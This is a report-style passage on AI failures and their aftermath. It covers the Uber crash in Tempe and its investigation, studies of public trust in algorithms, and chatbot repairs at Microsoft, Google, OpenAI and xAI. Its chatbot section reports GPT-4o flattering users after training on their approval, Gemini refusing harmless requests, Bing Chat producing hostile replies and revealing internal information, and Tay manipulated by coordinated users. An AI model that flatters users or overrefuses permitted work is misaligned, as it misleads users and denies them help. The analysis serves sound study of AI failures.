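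The evidence supports naming the operator's failure as a cause but gives little reason to put it above Uber's. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road, if the Volvo's automatic braking had been on, or if the software had kept its record of her movement. The operator's failure comes first in the finding apparently because she was the last person who could have intervened. That is a legitimate way to describe a crash, but it gives little guidance on preventing another. If she had been the whole problem, Uber could have solved it by hiring someone else, but it had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones.

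Arizona's place at the end of the list is also debatable. A 2015 order by the governor allowed companies to test automated cars without applying for permission or submitting a plan to keep operators alert. If the state had required such a plan, it might have noticed that Uber had one operator in each car and rarely checked on its operators. The effect of this requirement is hard to estimate because the state would have needed experts who could judge the plan.

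The NTSB found enough methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood to indicate strong impairment, but could not determine whether she failed to see the car or expected it to brake. The road's layout may also have contributed. The wide median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although it led to no crosswalk and signs beside it forbade crossing.

### Causes without a ranking

For *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham reanalysed the public investigative reports on the crash. He repeatedly compared passages and grouped the failures they describe, rather than ranking them, into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

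The NTSB's findings illustrate each. The structure of the test programme left one person as the last barrier after Uber removed the others. The organisation had cameras but seldom reviewed the footage. The technology discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. The epistemic problem, or problem of knowledge, was that Uber knew about jaywalkers and phone use but had no process for working out what these meant when combined with its software's limits. The culture let managers treat removing the second operator as a matter of efficiency.

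The epistemic category in Macrae's framework adds most to the NTSB's account. The NTSB asks whether Uber managed risks that it should have anticipated, while Macrae also asks how a developer learns what its system cannot do. That question applies to any new AI system, whether or not a person supervises it. But Macrae built the framework from a single crash and other people's investigations, so he could not find causes for which the investigators had gathered no evidence. The framework also doesn't rank causes, so a regulator with little time can't use it to decide what to fix first.

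### Only the operator faced charges

Prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, rather than what caused the crash. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken the case because the prosecutor in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest. She gave little explanation in her letter and returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about the operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

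A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reportedly settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

Largely as Elish's theory predicts, the state convicted the nearest human and did not charge the company that had designed her job. But the NTSB's wording cannot explain why Uber escaped charges, because Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its final report. Criminal law is a likelier explanation. A prosecutor can show a jury a video of a driver looking at her lap, but to prove that a corporation was criminally negligent, the prosecutor must usually connect a death to decisions made by many managers. Vasquez's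 case shows that a court can punish an individual without publicly examining how her employer ran its tests, particularly when a guilty plea replaces the trial.

### The six recommendations

In December 2019, the NTSB sent its six recommendations by letter to four recipients and asked each to reply within 90 days. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the fullest recent account of the recommendations' status, listed two as closed in August 2026.

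| Recommendation | Recipient | Request | What followed | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Submission remains voluntary | No closure listed |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports and decide whether the safeguards are adequate, including checks on operators' attention | NHTSA does not evaluate them | No closure listed |
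| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | No such requirement by the end of 2019, nor in the state's 2021 law | No closure listed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts review each application before the state grants a permit | None by the end of 2019; the 2021 law created no such review | No closure listed |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt the two measures proposed for Arizona | The association issued new testing guidelines in September 2020 | Closed December 2020 |
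| H-19-52 | Uber's self-driving unit | Finish building a safety management system | Uber began the work, then sold the unit | Closed April 2024 |

The NTSB closes recommendations that a recipient has rejected or that no longer apply, as well as those the recipient has fulfilled. Its summary gives only the dates, so it doesn't show which recommendations were fulfilled. The request to Uber stayed open for more than three years after Uber had sold the unit. The association of motor vehicle administrators has no power over the states, so it could satisfy its recommendation by sending information, even if no state acted on it.

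The two requests to NHTSA mattered most, because they would have covered every developer in the country. NHTSA had invited companies to submit reports on how they handled 12 aspects of safety, such as detecting objects and recording data. By late 2019 only 16 had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said some of the reports "read like marketing brochures" (*Regulators, Mount Up*, The Truth About Cars, 2019). The NTSB conceded that a performance standard for automated driving would be hard to write, and asked only that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and read them critically.

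NHTSA said that it would review the recommendations and, in a statement carried by The Nation Thailand, stressed that every vehicle then on the road needed a fully attentive operator. The crash had shown that this requirement gave little protection when nobody checked that operators met it. NHTSA's 2021 order required companies to report crashes, but those reports arrive after the harm, so regulators can't use them to check beforehand how a company keeps its operators awake and watching.

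The day after the NTSB adopted its report, its chairman told the Senate that such a gap can persist because NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles while the states regulate drivers (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). In a test car, software and a person share the driving, so either regulator can regard the main risk as the other's responsibility.

### Which reforms came from the crash

Uber's own changes have the clearest connection to Herzberg's death. The company stopped all road testing the next day, ordered internal and external reviews, and resumed nine months later with changes that match the causes closely:

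- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and it allows for jaywalking.
- It brakes at once in an emergency, even if it can only reduce the force of a collision, and it can build up braking four times as fast.
- The Volvo's emergency braking stays on, since Uber moved its own radars to other frequencies.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera system sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor if the one at the wheel looks away for several seconds.
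- A separate safety department, under experienced managers, oversees training and operations.

Uber made most of these changes before the NTSB published its final report, although investigators had raised problems with the company during their inquiry. Uber treated the crash as an organisational failure as well as a technical fault. The evidence that the changes worked is thin. In a simulation Uber ran, its newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but its engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. On the road, the company at first tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, which was too little driving at too low a speed to show whether the new system would prevent rare fatal crashes.

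In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competing developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The crash had damaged the programme, but it does not fully explain the sale. Investors including Toyota committed $1 billion to the unit in 2019, a year after Herzberg's death. The unit was expensive to run, and by the time of the sale the pandemic had cut Uber's revenue from rides.

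Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor had the state suspend Uber's testing. Other developers could continue, and at the end of 2019 they could still test with one operator and no application, as Uber had. In October 2018, the governor created an institute to research automated driving and recommend policy, but the NTSB did not count this as a change in the rules for testing. A 2021 law requires companies running cars without a human driver to file a statement of compliance and a plan for dealing with the police, but it does not provide the expert review of test plans that the NTSB wanted. The law mostly wrote the governors' earlier orders into statute, and because those orders came before the crash, it is weak evidence that the state had learned from the crash. The city of Tempe responded to the pedestrian's part in the crash by replacing the brick pattern with rocks and adding signs.

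The clearest regulatory effect was in Pennsylvania, where Uber had its headquarters for self-driving research. Members of the state's task force told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's methods had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. A developer seeking a permit had to explain how it would deal with tired or inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, it needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Applying was voluntary, but by late 2019 all six companies testing in the state had applied, and all used two operators. The state sent every application back for more information before approving it. The guidance so changed how companies behaved, though the NTSB cautioned that nobody had studied whether any state's rules made testing safer.

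The link to voluntary industry standards is looser. The safety organisation UL developed one such standard, UL 4600, with the company Edge Case Research and published it in April 2020. To follow it, a developer must assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe. The NTSB cited the draft as a sign of progress, but the standard is mainly for finished vehicles that need no human supervisor, not for test cars with an operator, so it would have done little to change Uber's staffing in Tempe. SAE, an engineering society, had published more relevant advice on training and overseeing test operators in March 2015, three years before Herzberg died, but no law required Uber to follow it.

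## How the public judges a technology after one failure

The NTSB took 20 months to explain the Tempe crash, but many people formed an opinion of it within days, from news reports and a short dashcam video. Such opinions can shape reform, because legislators and companies respond to them and jurors bring them to court. In experiments, people abandon a fallible algorithm too readily and assume that other algorithms share its faults, but they judge a machine less harshly if a human was supposed to be watching it. After a failure that happens to hurt nobody, they may even worry less than before.

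### Confidence after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants, on how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants practised on 15 students and learned how far off they had been, some saw the model's results instead, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

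The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the business students, and almost twice as large in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Of those who saw both their own results and the model's, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better bet on it significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform.

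The size of the effect varied. For people who saw both sets of results, the published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing the model perform and rejecting it in the first experiment, but only 0.12 to 0.23 in the others (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The loss of confidence may have been partly a correction. The control group trusted the model more than themselves, perhaps because they expected it to be nearly perfect, while those who had seen it perform trusted it and themselves about equally. They corrected too far, since the model still did better than they did. Participants also saw a series of moderate errors in a task nobody can do precisely, which is very different from hearing about one death.

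In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A driver who can take back the wheel has that kind of control, but a passenger in a robotaxi or a pedestrian in front of one does not. Most Americans still want the option of taking the wheel, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

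More recent work is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, Xin Qin and colleagues found that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable and the task does not require attention to their individual circumstances. This finding concerns attitudes to AI in general, so people could still lose confidence in a system after it makes errors.

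The kind of error also affects how people judge a technology. In experiments summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They therefore concluded too much from its failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find difficult. Two Waymo robotaxis hit the same towed truck, an obstacle that most human drivers would avoid without thinking. The mistake makes the cars look incompetent at everything, although they may be better than people at some tasks, such as watching in all directions at once.

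### From one system to the rest

A failure can also damage the reputation of systems that had no part in it. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) examined this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to miscalculate in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a fairly small difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers found nearly the same difference in a nationally representative sample of 300 and among 202 people with a background in technology.

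In a further study of 502 people, the researchers told everyone that 35–40% of such calculations were wrong on average, so that participants would not start with different assumptions about people and algorithms. The gap was larger, at 0.55 standard deviations. Participants thought that algorithms doing this work were more alike than people doing it, and this belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Their scores on a quiz about AI made no difference. In another study, the gap disappeared among participants told that the systems had little in common.

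Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the results do not directly show how much the article changed anyone's mind. But the last result suggests that a company can limit the damage from a competitor's failure by explaining how its own system differs, provided that the system really is different.

Longoni and colleagues call it an overgeneralisation to infer from one system's failure that another will fail, because public agencies build their own systems or buy them from different suppliers, so the systems are unlikely to be alike. That is reasonable for benefit offices in two states, but it would be a mistake not to generalise between two robotaxis running the same software. Chatbots are an intermediate case because different brands may use the same underlying model.

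### Blame when a human shares control

Whom people blame for a crash is a separate question from whether they would trust the car again. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about invented crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. In some versions, one of the two was driving correctly, but the other intervened and steered into the pedestrian. In others, the one driving made an error and the one supervising failed to step in, much as in the Tempe crash. Participants rated how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death, using 100-point scales.

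When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in both the first study, which had 786 participants, and the second. It was 11 points in a study that used realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Machines seem to receive less blame when a human is also involved. In the first study, a machine that was driving received 57 points of blame if its supervisor was human and 68 if its supervisor was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

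The researchers collected the data for the first two studies in 2017, so the Tempe crash cannot have influenced those answers. Awad and Levine conclude that the public may underreact to the machine's part in such crashes, and that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers. But a gap of 2.6 points in the most representative sample is too small to support predictions about verdicts, and jurors hear much more evidence than the participants read.

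The result is consistent with algorithm aversion, since someone can blame the operator and still refuse to get into the car. It also suggests that people will judge robotaxis more harshly than driver assistance, because in the second study a machine driving alone received 76 points, compared with 60 when a human supervised it.

### Fear of self-driving cars before and after Tempe

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Before the crash, the share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 (Fortune, 2017) to 63% late that year. After the crash, in spring 2018, it was 73% (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). It was still 71% in AAA's next survey, which *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* describes.

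By 2022 the share who were afraid had fallen to 55%, lower than before the crash. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported a jump to 68% in 2023. This rise was bigger than the one after Tempe. AAA published the 2023 figure months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, so that accident cannot explain the rise. The figure was 66% in 2024 and, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), 61% in January 2025.

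Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the 2025 sample as 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Two surveys of that precision must differ by about six points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The ten-point rise after Tempe exceeds that, but the fall from 2024 to 2025 does not, and the 2025 level is statistically indistinguishable from that of late 2017. People also move between fear and uncertainty. In 2024, 25% were unsure, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). The published shares imply that nearly half the net increase in fear since 2022 came from people who had been unsure, and the rest from people who had trusted the cars.

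Even the 2018 rise in fear had more than one possible cause. Five days after Elaine Herzberg died, a Tesla driver in California died in a crash while using Autopilot, and a survey that measures only fear cannot separate the effects of the two events. Some respondents may also not distinguish driver assistance from self-driving technology. In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% expected driver assistance with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision. People can also be afraid to ride in a self-driving car without believing that the technology will fail. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that 19% of respondents would be comfortable putting family members in a self-driving car, yet 55% thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029.

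Reluctance can also come from concerns other than safety, such as job losses, that a lower crash rate would not address. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of a late-2021 survey of 4,631 adults. More than 62% probably or definitely did not want to ride in a driverless car, about 85% expected the cars to destroy jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Better-educated and richer people were more willing to ride, but also more likely to expect these economic harms.

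Other polls use different questions, so they cannot extend the AAA series. In February 2026, 71% of adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Later that year, 55% told Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, that they were open to using robotaxis (Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*). The share who had tried such a vehicle was 5% in Pew's survey and 18% in Cox's. Robotaxi services grew between the two surveys, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

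People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of everyone else. In Cox's survey, 83% of riders said their opinion had improved. Some of this gap must exist because nervous people choose not to ride. Cox also relied on riders to remember what they had thought before.

Polls on regulation are weaker evidence of how failures affect opinion. In March 2026, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, commissioned a survey of 2,023 adults. *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (Yanni India News, 2026) reports that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would ease their concern. This shows that many people want rules, but a single survey cannot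 show that any failure was the reason. The survey also took place before the break-ins by AI agents became public that summer. To measure the effect of those break-ins, a pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same question about regulation before and after, as AAA did with fear of riding.

### Near misses that reassure

If nobody gets hurt, people may draw the opposite lesson from a failure. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to evaluate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another and escaped disaster by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one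 whose mission failed.

Near misses also affect what people do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) describes an experiment in which participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. A severe storm was 95% likely, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. The rover's survival was some evidence that it was sturdy, but the researchers had told both groups the odds, so that evidence hardly justifies so large a difference.

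How a near miss is described can reverse this effect. In experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

Suppose that a robotaxi's main software fails to notice a man stepping out from behind a van, and a separate emergency brake stops the car half a metre from him. One observer concludes that the car is dangerous because it missed a pedestrian in plain view. Another concludes that it is safe because its backup worked. The first is right about the main software, and the second is right about the emergency brake.

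Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the car has passed 100,000 pedestrians and the software has missed only this one.

- **The software.** If it misses one pedestrian in 100,000 on average, the chance of exactly one miss so far is 37%. If it misses one in a million, the chance is 9%. The event is therefore four times as likely with the worse software.
- **The brake.** If it works 99% of the time, it was almost certain to stop the car. If it works half the time, stopping was a coin toss. The event is therefore twice as likely with the better brake.

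Someone who had considered all these possibilities equally likely should now think worse of the software and better of the brake. Their estimate of the risk that the car will hit the next pedestrian rises only from 1.40 to 1.43 in a million, because these two changes almost cancel out. Neither observer can justify their confidence from this event alone. They would learn much more from repeated tests of the brake on a closed track.

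### Bias or reasonable caution

Some people see strong public reactions to AI failures as a bias that delays useful technology. Such a bias can cost people money. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model's forecasts earned an average bonus of $1.78, while the participants' own forecasts earned $1.38. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, rejecting them leads to more deaths and injuries. In a Cox survey reported by Marketplace, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Anyone who insists on that standard would reject a car that is only slightly safer, and more people would be hurt in the meantime.

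The best argument for a strong reaction to a single failure is that software is copied. A human driver who fails to notice a woman pushing a bicycle reveals little about other drivers, but if software fails to notice her, every car running the same version will probably do so in the same conditions. A fleet of 2,000 cars will encounter those conditions about 2,000 times as often as one driver would. An update can also introduce a new defect into the whole fleet overnight, and the safe miles driven on the old version would give no warning of it.

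But the fleet's safe miles are also evidence about every copy of the software. If the cars have driven far enough with the defect, their crash rate already reflects it, however strange the latest crash looks. The shared defect therefore justifies a fast and forceful response to that fault, such as keeping the whole fleet off certain roads until engineers fix it. It does not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, or that a competitor with different software has the same problem.

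The public often lacks the information to judge whether one system's failure applies to others. Study participants who learned that algorithms differed stopped treating them as interchangeable, but after a real crash, people may be unable to find out whether two cars share a fault. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, for example, lets companies keep the software version confidential.

Little evidence suggests that fear alone has held robotaxis back. In each AAA survey from 2023 to 2025, more than 60% of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles, yet by October 2026 robotaxis were operating in over a dozen American cities. With driver assistance, the greater danger may be that the public reacts too little, because people can always blame the driver, and the driver catches many of the system's errors.

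## How companies repair misbehaving chatbots

No US agency can recall a chatbot, so the company that runs it usually chooses the repair, often within hours. Acting quickly limits the harm, but it also encourages engineers to change whatever they can fastest, which may not be the part that failed.

### What each repair can reach

A chatbot's software sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model generates a reply, which a filter may check before the user sees it. To fix a misbehaving chatbot, companies can change any of these steps, replace the model, or change how they decide whether to release one.

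| Repair | How it works | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The company switches off the chatbot or one feature | The cause, which remains if the company switches the same product back on |
| Output filter | A separate program blocks forbidden replies or images | The model's tendency to produce them, and any product that uses the model without the filter |
| Limit on conversation length | The software ends and clears a chat before the model drifts | Failures in the first few messages |
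| Changed standing instructions | The company rewrites the system prompt | Habits from training that outweigh the instructions |
| Return to an earlier model | The company restores the previous version | Faults that the previous version already had |
| Retraining | New examples or ratings change the model's habits | Situations unlike those in the new training; it can also create new faults |
| New tests before release | The company blocks a version that fails | Faults that nobody thought to test for |

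Of these repairs, only retraining corrects a tendency in the model itself, and it is among the slowest. Companies therefore tend to make a quick repair and promise a deeper one, and outsiders can check the quick repair much more easily than the promise.

### Tay (2016)

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within hours the account was repeating racist messages, and then it began producing its own, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes. Tay had posted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

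In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and attributed the posts to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which the company did not identify. Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, studied how different groups of users interacted with it, and stress-tested it. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot used by about 40 million people in China.

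Hostile users were part of Tay's normal conditions, because Microsoft had put a chatbot that was supposed to improve through conversation on a site where any stranger could talk to it. The word "attack" therefore makes the failure sound more exceptional than it was. Microsoft wrote that it had designed the stress tests "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", so they may have revealed little about how Tay would respond to people who wanted the opposite. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph called Tay "artificial intelligence at its very worst" at the time and added that it was only the beginning.

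Taking a chatbot offline stops its misbehavior only while it stays offline. A week after Tay's launch, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing, and it posted about smoking drugs in front of the police before the company took it down again. Microsoft never relaunched it. Zo, the English-language chatbot that followed in December 2016, avoided politics and religion altogether, which reduced the risk of offensive remarks but also kept it from answering harmless questions.

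### Bing Chat (2023)

Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group of users in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that it ran on several Microsoft and OpenAI technologies, including GPT-4. Besides the insults and threats, users got the chatbot to give emotional or confused replies and to reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

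In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft explained that very long chats could "confuse" the model. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so dozens of emotional messages, many of them its own, can influence its replies more than the instructions at the start. Microsoft therefore limited each session to five turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply, and cleared the conversation afterwards. The company expected little inconvenience, because most users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

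It began relaxing the limits within days:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |

Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) gives the daily figures up to 24 February, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) gives the session figures up to 4 March. The session limit fell back to six on 6 March, which a Microsoft executive called a mistake, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023). Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports further increases after that.

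The session limit had doubled in 19 days. On 8 March, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that engineers' progress was "giving us confidence to expand the testing", in a post that Digital Trends (2023) reproduced. Microsoft did not say how often the chatbot misbehaved at five, eight or ten turns, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had improved or the company had given in to users who wanted longer chats. When it first eased the limits, Microsoft also announced a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative" (Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*), which let people choose a chattier assistant.

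### Gemini's images of people (2024)

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. On 22 February, Google switched off that feature and left the rest of the chatbot running.

The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes (*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, 2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but had failed to exclude requests for which a range made no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting. Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended, so it misclassified harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

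Both faults were side effects of precautions. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with earlier image generators, and anyone who tested it only with requests for football players or dog walkers would have thought the tuning worked. To find the fault, testers also needed to request images in which variety would be inappropriate. Raghavan did not say what Google had tested before the launch, but he promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

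Gemini's ability to generate images of people returned in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first for paying users. Google did not let it produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. Raghavan had declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive images, promising only that Google would act when it found a problem.

### GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025)

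On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the feedback for two days. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it rewrote the system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

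OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is much longer, describes how approval from users changed the model. The programmer Simon Willison found the first explanation lacking in detail but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

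In the final stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal could favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole also weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

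For example, a user might ask about a weak business plan, and the model could reply honestly or flatter him.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Total if thumbs count for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Each signal's scores for the replies are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. Training favours the flattering reply when the thumbs signal's weight is above 37.5%. OpenAI has not published the weights it used. It also thinks that other changes in the update, including changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of a user, may together have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

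OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, but the people at risk here were ordinary users seeking advice. The company also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, relying on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and amount of use. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would naturally do well on these measures, so the comparison had much the same blind spot as the training.

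The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impression against good test results and popularity with users, and chose to launch.

OpenAI then changed its rules for launches. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if OpenAI cannot measure them precisely and the statistics look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. But OpenAI still decides when a concern is serious enough to delay a product, and outsiders rarely learn of the launches it blocks.

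### Sycophancy after the repair

Restoring the old model removed only the flattery that the update had added. OpenAI's clearest evidence of further progress is its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a sycophancy test where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own products, so this is weaker evidence than an outside measurement would be.

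Outside researchers have found sycophancy in other companies' models too. For *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, with rates for individual models between 57% and 62%. Most of these changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, but in 15% of all cases a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These tests preceded OpenAI's April update, so the problem did not begin with that update.

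*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers personal advice, which is closer to what went wrong in April. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments, participants rated the flattering replies higher in quality and trusted them more. A company that trains on users' approval will therefore still have an incentive to make its models flattering, even after it fixes one version.

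When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, families had sued the company over suicides linked to the chatbot.

### Grok's antisemitic posts (2025)

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account that replies to users' posts on X, the social network xAI owns. In May 2025, the account denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and published the prompt.

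The praise for Hitler followed two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally reintroduced old instructions that led Grok to copy the tone of the X posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

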